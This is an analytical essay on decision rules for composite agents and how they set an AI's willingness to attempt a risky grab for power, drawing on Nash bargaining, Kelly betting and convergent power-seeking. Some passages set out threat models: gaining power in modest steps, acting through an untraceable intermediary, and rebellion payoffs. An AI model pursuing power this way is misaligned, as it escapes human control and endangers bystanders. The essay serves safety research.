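The strongest argument for multiplying may be that it resists fanaticism, in which a very unlikely theory dictates decisions because it claims enormous stakes. In their example, Heiyau is almost certain that insects can't suffer. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so if she adds, her small doubt can lead her to devote nearly all her time and money to them. Scaling up a theory's values doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product, but an unlikely theory can still decide the outcome. Suppose a theory with 99% of the weight values the steady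 plan at 1,001 above its zero point and the grab at 1,000, while a theory with 1% of the weight values them at 1 and 2. Moving from the steady plan to the grab reduces the first theory's gain by about a tenth of a percent and doubles the second's, so the agent chooses the grab. The first theory has a weak bargaining position because, by its standards, no agreement would be far worse than either plan.

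A compromise between theories can also look like caution when no risk is involved. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Completely blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. Partly blocking both kills every animal, and leaving both alone saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory counts the animals equally, while the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Both rank leaving the shafts alone second, and that option has the largest Nash product if each theory's zero point is the death of all the animals. An observer might think the agent was avoiding risk, although it knows how many animals each option will save.

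### Opposed beliefs

Suppose the components again share everything equally and value it linearly, but disagree about the grab's chance of success. The first puts it at 50% and the second at 0.1%. By their own estimates, the first expects 250.25 units from the grab and the second expects just under one.

With both zero points at 0, the product is about 250 for the grab and 30.25 for the steady plan, so the agent attempts the grab, as it would if it added the two expectations. The grab has the larger product because it multiplies the optimist's expectation by 45.5 and divides the doubter's by only 5.5. If the agent can randomise, it attempts the grab 60% of the time.

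Making the doubter more pessimistic wouldn't stop the grab. Even if it were certain of failure, it would still expect half a unit, and the product would be about 125. An optimist who put the chance of success above 12% could outweigh any amount of doubt. If the doubter put the chance at 0.1%, an estimate of only 6.0% from the optimist would be enough under the product, and 1.9% under the sum.

This is worrying because the optimist may be wrong. If the doubter's estimate is correct, the agent has given up 11 units for a gamble worth about two. An optimist has less influence over the expected logarithm. If each component applies it with its own probabilities, the composite acts on the average of their estimates, which here is about 25%, below the required 34.7%. An optimist paired with this doubter would need to put the chance of success at 69% or higher for the composite to attempt the grab.

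The doubter has a veto under the product of expectations. If the steady plan sets the zero points, the doubter expects the grab to leave it 4.5 units below its own zero point, so the agent can't attempt it. The optimist can't win the doubter's consent by offering it a larger share either. Even if the doubter received everything, 1,000 units after a success and one after a failure, it would expect only about two units and would still prefer the 5.5 it expects from the steady plan.

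By contrast, a component that objects only because it would get none of the winnings can easily be won over with a share of them. In the winner-takes-all case with a 99% chance of success, B would give up its veto in return for about 5.6 units of the prize. If both components expect to gain from the grab, neither will use a veto. The original running example still has a break-even chance of 10/999 when the zero points are set at the steady plan.

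### A cautious component with a veto

Economists have also studied how a bargainer's attitude to risk affects the terms it gets. Roth and Rothblum (1982) begin *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* with a result that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler helped establish the year before. Nash's solution predicts that risk aversion is a disadvantage when the parties bargain over riskless outcomes.

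For example, suppose two components are certain to get 1,000 units and must agree on how to divide them. Each component's zero point is the 5.5 units it would get from the steady plan. If both have linear utility, they get 500 units each. If one instead has utility equal to the square root of its units, its share falls to 361. Each further unit adds less to that component's utility, so the product is highest when the linear component gets the larger share.

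This can reverse when the agreement itself is a gamble. Roth and Rothblum explain that a more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept an agreement that might leave it worse off than no agreement. The grab is such a gamble, because failure leaves each component with half a unit instead of 5.5. If the components bargain in advance over how to divide the prize, the cautious one gets 451 units when the chance of success is 20%, and 594, more than the linear component, when it is 10%. Below about 5.6%, no division is acceptable to both.

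These results assume that the bargainers know each other's preferences. Osborne studied a model in which they don't, and each waits for the other to give in. He found that an increase in one party's risk aversion can make the other worse off, even though Nash's model with riskless outcomes predicts the opposite. A party may also want to appear more risk-averse than it is. If the components of an agent report their own utilities, scale invariance removes the incentive to exaggerate how much they care, but they might still gain by misreporting their attitude to risk.

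A veto can make one cautious component a much stronger safeguard. The table compares the rules for the earlier pair of a linear component and a CARA component (α = 0.1), with equal shares and no randomising. The CARA component would need a 39% chance of success if it decided alone.

| Rule | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.7% |
| Product of expectations, zero points at no resources | 4.8% |
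| Product of expectations, zero points at the steady plan | 39.3% |

With a veto, the more cautious component sets the threshold for the whole agent. A larger share of the prize wouldn't make it accept worse odds, because 500 units already bring its utility close to the maximum. But it has a veto only if its zero point is what it would get from the steady plan. If each zero point were instead the half unit left after a failure, the break-even chance would be only 6.3%.

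## How the zero point, the cost of failure and the size of the prize set the caution

When the components win and lose together, the expected logarithm is the only one of the three ways of multiplying that makes the composite more cautious than the components are. Its break-even chance for the grab was 34.7%. That figure depends on three amounts, all measured from the zero point: the total w that the steady plan yields, the total f that failure leaves, and the prize W.

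With two components that share equally, the halves cancel as before, and the agent is indifferent when

p ln W + (1 − p) ln f = ln w

Subtracting ln f from both sides and dividing gives the break-even chance:

p* = ln(w/f) / ln(W/f)

The formula holds for any number of components with fixed shares. It is easiest to read in factors of ten. In the running example, the steady plan is 1.04 factors of ten above failure and the prize is three factors of ten above failure, so the formula gives 1.04/3, or about 0.347.

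The break-even chance of success depends heavily on how much the agent would have left after failing. If failure left 5 units instead of 1, the break-even chance would fall to 14.9%, and if it left 10 units, to 2.1%. If it left a tenth of a unit, the agent would need a 51% chance. So an agent that could insure itself, or protect some of its resources before the attempt, would accept much worse odds.

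### Moving the zero point

Suppose the zero point for total resources moves from 0 to −100, and each component's zero point moves by half as much. The steady plan is now worth 111, failure 101 and success 1,100. The break-even chance of success is ln(111/101) / ln(1,100/101), or about 4%. The gamble itself is the same, but measured from the new zero point, failure leaves the agent with 9% less than the steady plan would, compared with 91% less before.

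| Zero point for total resources | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1.4% |
| −100 | 4.0% |
| −10 | 14.3% |
| 0 | 34.7% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% |
| 0.9 | 50.1% |
| 0.99 | 60.0% |
| 1 | refuses at any chance below 100% |

As the zero point moves down, the logarithm becomes nearly straight over the range of possible outcomes, so the break-even chance approaches the weighted sum's 1.0%.

A commenter on *The Geometric Expectation* ran into the same problem with a coin toss that pays either one cent or $100. The geometric mean of the two payments is $1, which seems far too low a price. Another commenter answered that you maximise your total bank balance, not the addition to it. For someone who already has $1,000, the geometric mean of the two possible totals is $1,048.81, so the toss is worth almost $49.

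That answer works for a gambler with one account, but it is less clear what to count as the wealth of an agent with wider concerns. Setting the zero point at −100 has the same effect as giving the agent 100 extra units it can't lose, so anything it values that isn't at risk makes it bolder. Another of Garrabrant's essays, *Local memes against geometric rationality*, considers an agent that wants to geometrically maximise the paperclips in a quantum multiverse. If most of those paperclips exist regardless of what the agent does, its gambles change the total only slightly, so it should be nearly risk-neutral about them.

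### Ruin

If failure leaves a gain of exactly zero, the logarithm of that gain is minus infinity. Multiplying minus infinity by even a one-in-a-billion probability of failure still gives minus infinity, so no prize can make up for the risk. The agent therefore refuses to try to grab power even with a 99.9999% chance of success.

This protection disappears if failure leaves any gain, so an agent that refuses every risk of losing everything may still accept a fairly large risk of losing almost everything. In the last rows of the table, the break-even chance rises slowly as failure gets closer to the zero point. It reaches 90% only when failure leaves a gain of about 10⁻¹⁷ units.

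If the zero point is the status quo, an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its gains treats any outcome without a gain as ruin. An agent that has 11 units and counts its gains from there would prefer a guaranteed hundredth of a unit to a gamble that almost always pays 1,000 but has one chance in ten thousand of leaving it where it started. Almost everything an agent might do carries some such chance, and doing nothing also gains exactly zero. The product of expectations is much more lenient with the same zero point because it requires a positive gain only on average, not in every outcome.

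*Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, an essay from 2024, counts the refusal to risk ruin as an advantage of maximising the geometric expectation. Suppose you think that life on Earth is good overall and that no life exists anywhere else. You can take a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second, fully populated Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. The gamble yields 1.02 Earths on average, so someone who maximises expected value has to accept it. The economist Tyler Cowen once put this question to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he would take the gamble. Someone who maximises the geometric expectation refuses, because the gamble's geometric expectation is 2^0.51 × 0^0.49, which is zero.

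Many people will agree with refusing this gamble, but the rule would also require refusing it if the chance of a second Earth were 99.99%. The essay gives another case in which only 1,000 people are left. One option has a 51% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, and the other saves 500 people chosen at random. Each person has a slightly better chance of surviving under the first option, yet the geometric expectation is higher for the second, which again conflicts with the Pareto condition. The conflict is extreme if the first option is 99% likely to save everyone and the second saves only one person, because the second still has the higher geometric expectation.

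The refusal also depends on there being no life elsewhere. If 25 other populated Earths existed, far away and unaffected by the gamble, the same rule would accept it at 51%. The essay acknowledges this dependence and cites the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's objection that someone who followed the rule might spend a fortune studying distant galaxies to make a decision that affects only people on Earth. The essay replies that this may not be absurd, since ten deaths seem to matter more when only ten people are left. It adds that every nonlinear utility function has the same feature, but CARA utility functions are an exception, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome never changes a CARA agent's choices.

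The essay also objects that the rule violates the continuity axiom, a standard condition of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if you prefer C to B and B to A, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is ruin, no such mixture exists, because any chance of A makes the mixture worse than B. The rule also gives every option with a chance of ruin the same score. Since a careful reasoner never assigns ruin a probability of exactly zero, all real options would tie.

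The essay suggests fixing this by choosing the option with the lowest chance of ruin and using the geometric expectation of the remaining outcomes only to break ties. This makes it possible to rank the options again, but it may not discourage grabs. Suppose the steady plan has a 5% chance of leaving the agent with nothing, perhaps because a rival might take its resources, and the grab has a 4% chance. The revised rule chooses the grab, even if success would leave the agent with less than the steady plan usually would.

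One commenter on the essay argues that you have to decide how to assign numbers to "goodness" before taking their geometric average, and that if the numbers were already logarithmic, the ordinary average would be the right one.

### Very large prizes

The prize enters the formula only through its logarithm, so raising it lowers the break-even chance slowly toward zero. If an agent has 10⁶ units and would have 1 unit left after a failure, the break-even chance for a prize of 10⁴⁰ units is 6/40, or 15%. If failure would leave 10⁵ units, the break-even chance is 1/35, or 2.9%. If the agent would lose only a tenth of its resources, it is 0.13%.

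We can turn the formula around and ask how large a prize it takes to tempt the agent at given odds:

W = f × (w/f)^(1/p)

In the running example, a 1% chance of success requires a prize of 11¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴ units, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is very cautious by most standards, but a large enough prize would still justify the gamble, however long the odds.

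The same is true of every utility function without an upper limit, as long as failure has a finite utility. A chance p of the prize contributes p times the prize's utility, so a large enough prize can outweigh any fixed loss.

Economists learned this from an old puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays you $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. You have a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite. But three times out of four you win $4 or less, and hardly anyone would pay much to play.

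Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed in 1738 that people value money by its logarithm. A logarithmic agent with no other wealth would value the game at exactly $4, because the average number of flips is two. But in 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the puzzle back. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists such prizes: $10² for heads on the first flip, $10⁴ on the second, $10⁸ on the third, with the exponent doubling each time. The base-10 logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, the same numbers as the dollar prizes in the original game, so the logarithmic agent values the new game more highly than any sure amount.

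### A reply to Menger

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger made a mathematical error by leaving out the ticket price when he added up the utility of the prizes and found it infinite. As the price approaches the player's entire wealth, the logarithm of what remains falls towards minus infinity. On Bernoulli's original calculation, which treats buying the ticket and receiving the prize as separate changes in utility, this loss is enough to make the player refuse.

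Later economists usually calculate the expected logarithm of the player's final wealth instead. In Menger's game the smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so spending all of it on a ticket carries no risk. Peters finds that a logarithmic player would borrow and pay up to about 7.4 times their wealth, the price at which the worst outcome is bankruptcy. A player who pays just under that price has a 50% chance of ending up with almost nothing.

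So a logarithmic player declines at some finite price, which Menger and the economists who followed him had denied. But the player declines only if the worst case would leave nothing. The grab in the running example leaves one unit after a failure, so Peters's correction doesn't protect against it. Peters also warns against following the rule literally in Menger's game. He defends the logarithm as a guide to gambles that someone can repeat many times, whereas a gamble like Menger's would be "a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity".

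Another reply is that real prizes are finite. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey said that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which rejects the demand for bounded utility, notes that if the amounts at stake are limited, their utility is finite even when the utility function is unbounded. A limit on the prize also sets a minimum break-even chance for the grab. If no prize could exceed 10⁴⁰ units, the agent in the running example would never accept a chance below 2.6%.

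However, the floor depends on how firmly the agent believes in the limit. Hájek and Smithson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call the puzzle contagious, because the expectation becomes infinite again if the agent gives any nonzero probability to the banker keeping the promise.

### A ceiling on utility

A ceiling on utility works however large the agent believes the prize to be. The mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested one in 1728, ten years before Bernoulli's paper, writing that he would get no more pleasure from a larger sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. If utility stops rising at 2²⁴ dollars, about $16.8 million, the St. Petersburg game is worth $25 even to someone who values every dollar below the limit equally. Without the ceiling, almost all of the game's infinite expected value comes from prizes that nobody could expect to win.

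If U is a utility function with a ceiling, the break-even chance can never fall below

(U(w) − U(f)) / (ceiling − U(f))

The table applies this to the running example, with CARA components that each have α = 0.1.

| Prize | Sum of linear utilities | Expected logarithm | Sum of CARA utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1% | 52.1% | 39.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 34.7% | 39.3% |
| 10⁶ | 0.001% | 17.4% | 39.3% |
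| 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 10³⁹ | 2.6% | 39.3% |

The logarithmic agent is more cautious than the CARA agent for prizes up to about 440 units. Above that, the CARA agent is more cautious, and the gap widens as the prize grows.

In their report for Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA for AI systems partly because it puts a ceiling on utility. Without a ceiling, they argue, some possible payoff from rebellion would always outweigh whatever humans offered for cooperation. This holds for a logarithmic AI if a failed rebellion leaves it with something. In their example, however, a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and so does cooperation if the humans break their promise to pay. A logarithmic AI with its zero point at no resources would score both options at minus infinity and have no basis for choosing between them.

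A ceiling on utility helps only if the agent is fairly close to it. With α = 0.001 instead of 0.1, the CARA composite would accept a 0.5% chance of a large enough prize, because 11 units would then be worth only a tiny fraction of its maximum utility. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* makes the same point about bounded utility as a common defence against "Pascal's mugging", in which someone extracts a payment by promising an enormous reward with a very small probability. An agent far below its ceiling is still vulnerable, and assuming that it is near the ceiling may reflect a lack of imagination about how much better things could be.

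One could also ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed disregarding anything less likely than one in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 disregards a similar chance of dying within a day. This rule would stop some muggings, but it wouldn't affect the agent that accepts the 10⁴⁰ prize at a probability of 2.9%.

### Choosing the zero point

A designer who uses the expected logarithm thus sets much of the agent's caution by choosing a zero point, which has no obvious correct value. Garrabrant defines the geometric expectation only for non-negative quantities, and he recommends it for what he calls natural features of the world or the self. Wealth has a natural zero, at least for someone who can't go into debt, but welfare doesn't. A life can contain more suffering than happiness, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

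The usual remedy is to exclude every option that leaves somebody below zero, but this works poorly when outcomes are uncertain, because nearly every option could do so. Replacing negative gains with a very small positive number keeps those options available, but the size of that number then determines the break-even chance, just as f does in the formula.

Setting the zero point at what the components would get without an agreement creates a different problem, because that amount can change while the payoffs from the steady plan and the grab stay the same. Suppose an outsider could credibly threaten to leave the composite 100 units in debt if its components failed to agree. That would move the zero point from 0 to −100 and lower the break-even chance from 34.7% to 4.0%. A promise of 0.9 units if they failed to agree would instead raise the break-even chance to 50.1%. With three or more components,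 even the meaning of "without an agreement" is unclear, because two might still cooperate after the third left. Fixing the zero point at no resources avoids these problems, since no threat or change of alliance can move it.

A commenter on *The Geometric Expectation* suggested that an agent with bounded utility could add a constant to make all its utilities positive. Another asked how large the constant should be, since the agent's choices depend on it. For CARA components with α = 0.1, whose utility is 0 with no resources, the expected logarithm of their utilities gives a break-even chance of 71.5% in the running example. Adding 1 to each component's utility lowers it to 47.3%, and adding 10 lowers it to 40.4%. Neither a larger constant nor a larger prize can lower it below the 39.3% that the same components would require if the composite added their utilities. The zero point still matters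 when utility has a ceiling, but a poor choice of it does much less damage than it does without one.

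## Why the cautious rule still accumulates resources

If the steady plan yielded 12 units instead of 11, it would score higher under every rule in the comparison. With linear components, the sum would rise from 11 to 12, the product would rise from 30.25 to 36, and the product's logarithm would also rise. CARA components would gain too, though each extra unit would add less than the last. An agent using any of these rules will therefore take a sure gain that all its components share.

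An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its resources accepts sure gains. If it can also bet repeatedly and choose how much to stake, its resources grow faster in the long run than they would under the other rules.

### The Kelly criterion

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, discovered this while working on the theory of communication. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. If the wire were always accurate, the gambler would stake everything he had and double his money each time. Kelly asked how much the gambler should stake if the wire is sometimes wrong.

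Staking everything still gives the highest average wealth. Suppose a bettor has a 55% chance of doubling whatever he stakes each round, and otherwise loses the stake. If he stakes everything for ten rounds, he ends with 2.6 times his starting wealth on average. But that average comes entirely from the 0.25% chance that he wins all ten rounds, and he ends with nothing if he loses any of them.

Now suppose he stakes a fixed fraction x of his current wealth each time. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + x and a loss multiplies it by 1 − x. Over many rounds, the proportion of wins comes close to the chance of winning, p, so the logarithm of his wealth grows each round by about

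p ln(1 + x) + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

This is largest when x = 2p − 1, which is 10% for a 55% chance. The table compares this stake with some others.

| Share of wealth staked | Logarithmic growth per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | 43 times the start |
| 10% | 0.50% | 150 times the start |
| 20% | −0.01% | 0.87 times the start |
| 40% | −4.5% | almost nothing |
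| 100% | none, since one loss is fatal | nothing |

Kelly showed that in a game that never ends, a bettor who always stakes the best fraction of their money will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction.

The growth formula is the expected logarithm of wealth after one bet. When the components' shares are fixed and their zero points are 0, the expected logarithm of the Nash product ranks gambles in the same way, so a composite that uses it is a Kelly bettor. This rule refuses the grab at a one-in-five chance, but it is also the rule most likely to make the agent rich. With linear components, a composite that uses the weighted sum, the product of expectations or the expected product would stake everything in each of the ten rounds and end up broke 99.75% of the time.

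The Kelly strategy is cautious only compared with those rules. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes it as rather aggressive, because the stakes are high and wealth fluctuates a lot. In the example above, the Kelly bettor still has about a 6% chance of being behind after 1,000 rounds. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), a study of how people bet on a biased coin, says that logarithmic utility implies a higher tolerance for risk than most people have.

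### A bargain between possible selves

Kelly's argument relies on a long series of bets. Garrabrant offers another derivation, which he thinks applies even to a single bet. If you have $100 and can bet at even odds on either side of a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads, one of your possible future selves will see heads and the other will see tails. If each owns a share of your money equal to its probability, the first bets its $60 on heads and the second bets its $40 on tails. The bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads. This is 20% of your money, the same fraction that Kelly's formula gives (2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2).

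This simple version works only if you can take either side of the bet at the same fair odds. Suppose a winning dollar earns only 95 cents. The separate bets would leave you with $117 after heads and $78 after tails, and you would be paying the bookmaker to bet against yourself. Garrabrant's solution is for the two selves to reach a Nash bargain. Each has utility linear in money, each zero point is no money, and the weights are the probabilities, so they maximise

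(wealth after heads)^0.6 × (wealth after tails)^0.4

The best single bet is then $17.89 on heads. It still leaves $117 after heads, but it raises the amount after tails to $82.11.

This bargain is only between possible futures. To get the expected logarithm, a designer also needs the bargain between components, which by itself left the agent in the running example risk-neutral.

Garrabrant's picture also suggests how to handle components with different beliefs. He adds a friend who has another $100 and thinks the coin has a 90% chance of landing tails. The friend bets $80 on tails and you bet $20 on heads, so together you have a net $60 on tails. A single bettor with $200 who thought you and your friend were equally likely to be right would put the chance of tails at 65%, and would also bet $60 on tails. If the coin lands heads, you have $120 and your friend has $20, so your opinion counts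 six times as much as your friend's in the pair's next bet. After seeing heads, the single bettor would also give your view exactly six times as much weight as your friend's.

In a composite that worked like this, an overconfident component would lose influence as it lost bets. That would help with the earlier problem of an optimist persuading the agent to attempt a power grab, but only if many small bets came first. If the first bet were one large grab, the optimist could do all the damage before it lost any influence.

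Garrabrant also uses this idea to explain why some gamblers stake half of what Kelly recommends. Suppose you think a coin has a 60% chance of heads, but the market odds imply it is fair, and you aren't sure which is right. If you apply the Kelly rule to half your money using your own estimate, and defer to the market with the other half by not betting it, you stake 10% of your total instead of 20%.

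### What changes when the agent can't stake a part

Kelly said his theory requires that the bettor can reinvest his winnings and vary how much he stakes. He illustrated the first requirement with a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week without reinvesting what he wins. That gambler should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, because his winnings add up instead of multiplying.

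The grab in the running example fails the second requirement. It puts 10 of the agent's 11 units at risk for a profit of 989, and the agent can't risk less. Suppose for a moment that it could stake any amount at the same odds. For a bet that pays b units of profit per unit staked, the Kelly stake as a fraction of wealth is

x = p − (1 − p)/b

Here b is 98.9. With a 2% chance of success, the agent would stake about 1% of its resources. With a 20% chance, it would stake 2.1 units and end with 220 units if it succeeded or 8.9 if it failed. It would value this bet the same as having 16.9 units for certain, but it values the full grab at only four units.

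If the agent could choose how much to stake, it would stake something whenever the chance of success was above 10/999, the same threshold as for the weighted sum. So its refusal to attempt the grab below 34.7% depends on the grab being all or nothing. It would choose to risk as much as 10 units only if the chance of success were above 91%. Between 34.7% and 91%, it would prefer a smaller bet, but it attempts the full grab because its only alternative is to stake nothing.

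An agent probably can't scale an attempt to seize control of a government down to a tenth of its normal size, since even a partial attempt would alert people who could then act against the whole agent. But it might find ways to risk less, such as working through an intermediary that nobody could trace back to it. The bet would then be divisible, and the agent's logarithmic caution would affect how much it staked instead of whether it tried.

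### Power gained in steps

An agent can also spread a large gain over time. Suppose it can take 30 steps in succession, each with a 99% chance of doubling its resources and a 1% chance of cutting them to a tenth. If it maximizes the expected logarithm of its resources, it accepts any such step with a chance of success above ln 10 / ln 20, or about 77%. Each step has the same proportional effect, so this threshold stays the same and the agent accepts all 30.

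If every step succeeds, the agent ends with about a billion times its starting resources. The chance of this is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so there is a 26% chance of at least one setback. A single setback still leaves it with more than 50 million times what it had at the start, and none of the gambles it took would alarm a cautious investor.

Under the same test, the agent would still accept all 30 steps if each had only an 80% chance of success, although its chance of avoiding every setback would be about one in 800. The typical result, 24 successes and six failures, would multiply its resources by about 17.

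The total risk may matter more to other people than the risk of each step. The agent counts a setback only as a loss of its own resources, so any harm to bystanders from failed steps wouldn't affect its calculation unless one of its components gave weight to that harm. A rule that forbids a single large bid for power can therefore allow an agent to become just as powerful through a series of modest ones. The rule still forbids any step that might leave the agent with nothing, because maximizing the expected logarithm rules out any risk of ruin.

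### Wealth pulls two ways

As a logarithmic agent accumulates resources, it becomes more willing to take some gambles and less willing to take others. For example, an agent with wealth w accepts an even chance of winning 110 units or losing 100 only when (w + 110)(w − 100) is greater than w², which is true once w exceeds 1,100.

The same happens with any gamble whose possible loss is fixed. If the agent in the running example had 1,000 units instead of 11, it would risk losing the same 10 units to gain the same 989 even if the chance of success were only 1.4%.

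An all-or-nothing grab has the opposite effect. Suppose success always brings the agent's total to 1,000 units and failure always leaves it with one, whatever it had before. The table shows the chance of success the agent would need to accept the gamble.

| Resources before the grab | Expected logarithm | Weighted sum, linear components |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 34.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 9.9% |
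| 500 | 90.0% | 49.9% |
| 900 | 98.5% | 90.0% |

Under both rules, the agent needs better odds as it gets richer, because it has more to lose and less to gain. The logarithmic agent starts from a higher threshold, and once it has half of the prize, it needs a nine-in-ten chance of winning.

To deter a wealthy agent, people would therefore need to ensure that it loses nearly everything if a grab for power fails. If the worst penalty is a fixed fine, or the loss of one copy among thousands, the agent will become more willing to try as it grows richer.

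### Does repetition undo caution?

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against a version of an idea that Kelly's result might suggest, that any risk becomes acceptable if the agent takes it often enough. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he describes offering some lunch colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead.

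Samuelson's colleague was right about the odds. The 100 bets would win him $5,000 on average, and he would have about one chance in 2,300 of losing money. But he could lose as much as $10,000, and Samuelson proved that somebody who maximises expected utility can't always choose as his colleague did. If they would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way, they must refuse the whole series. After 99 rounds they would refuse the last bet, so a series of 100 is no better than a series of 99. The same reasoning removes the 99th bet, then the 98th, and so on back to the first.

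Samuelson thought his colleague was confusing adding risks with subdividing one. Taking 100 bets of the original size adds risks, while taking 100 bets of $2 against $1 subdivides the original risk. Anyone with a smooth utility function will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough. Insurance also works by subdividing risk, as did the earlier example in which 100 components shared one gamble.

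The theorem has a demanding condition, as Samuelson acknowledged in his last footnote. If a single bet would become acceptable at a higher level of wealth, a long series might be acceptable from the start. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a series of good bets that would each be unacceptable alone is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

Suppose each dollar above somebody's present wealth adds 1 to their utility and each dollar below it subtracts 2.5. A single lunch bet changes their expected utility by 100 − 125 = −25, so they refuse it. Two bets give them a quarter-chance of gaining $400, a half-chance of gaining $100 and a quarter-chance of losing $200. The expected change is 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so they accept the pair. This is consistent with expected utility theory, because they would refuse the bet only near their present wealth. Whether they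 win or lose the first bet, a second would raise their expected utility by 50, so the condition of Samuelson's theorem doesn't hold.

A logarithmic agent doesn't behave like this. It accepts one lunch bet if it has more than $200, but to commit to two in advance it needs about $248, and to commit to 100 it needs just over $10,000, the most it could lose. *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers with decreasing absolute risk aversion* proves a general result of this kind for utility functions whose local risk aversion falls as wealth rises. The wealth needed to accept a series of favourable bets increases with the number of bets. (A CARA agent resists repetition more simply, because a bet it refuses once is one it refuses at every level of wealth.)

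This matters for an AI that can commit itself to a long series of gambles, perhaps by building a successor to make them. If it refuses a single gamble under the expected logarithm, it will also refuse many independent copies of that gamble offered as one package, though it might accept if it could make the bets smaller.

Samuelson also rejected the claim that everyone investing for the long run should follow Kelly. A Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than somebody who uses another fixed fraction, but that doesn't make the Kelly fraction best for every utility function. In a 1963 paper, he had already considered a rule of always picking whichever option will more probably leave you better off. Someone following this rule would accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people could afford to do. The rule can also lead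 to circular preferences. Suppose X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. Someone following the rule would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but would also prefer Z to X, because Z does better in about three cases out of four if the two are independent.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) works out what investors with other utility functions would do over a long horizon. (This Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.) It studies utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, under which an investor responds to a given proportional gamble in the same way at every level of wealth. It finds that such an investor behaves like a Kelly bettor with distorted beliefs. An investor less cautious than the logarithmic one bets as if good results were more frequent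 than they are, and a more cautious one bets as if they were less frequent. The logarithmic investor's choices depend on the typical sequence of results, but the other investors' choices depend on sequences that almost never happen, because those sequences have such a large effect on utility when they do.

In the 55% bet, a bettor whose utility is the square root of wealth stakes 19.8% of their wealth, as if the chance of winning were 59.9%. After 1,000 rounds, the median such bettor is only 7% richer. A bettor whose utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, stakes 5.0%, as if the chance were 52.5%.

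The square-root bettor corresponds to a composite that averages a Nash product of two components, each with a weight of a quarter. So a small change in how a designer wrote the weights would be enough to turn an agent that typically multiplies its resources by 150 into one that typically gains nothing, in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune.

These long-run arguments have little bearing on a final gamble, and a grab that would decide who controls most of the world's resources might well be the last gamble that matters. Kelly himself wrote that if the betting stopped after a known number of rounds, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke compared with being rich. Garrabrant also accepts that it is hard to justify optimising for the long run when only a few rounds remain, although he thinks his argument about possible selves still applies.

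### Power as a goal for almost any agent

Resources are one form of power, and researchers have long argued that agents with very different aims would have reason to seek power. They call power a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning that it is useful for a wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes this claim precise. At any point in a decision, an agent has a set of lotteries it could bring about, each assigning a probability to every outcome. Tarsney treats having power as having a wide range of these lotteries available.

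In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some others. An agent that maximises expected utility can't do worse with the larger set, because it can ignore the extra options. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about the agent's goals, it is more likely to choose the larger set. If that set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, any such agent that cares at all about which outcome occurs will strictly prefer it. Money or computing power might expand an agent's options in roughly this way by making it better at pursuing whatever goals it has.

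Multiplying an agent's objectives doesn't remove this reason to seek power. An agent that maximises the expected product of its objectives, or the expected logarithm of that product, is maximising an expected utility, so a larger set of lotteries can't lower the best value it can achieve. The same is true of an agent that maximises the product of expectations, provided that it carries out its plan, even though that product isn't an expected utility.

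Tarsney also shows that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. The most it will accept is 100% minus its break-even chance of success. In the running example, this is a 65% risk of failure for an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm. Tarsney assumes that every outcome has a finite utility, so his result doesn't cover a logarithmic agent that failure would ruin. That agent accepts no risk at all.

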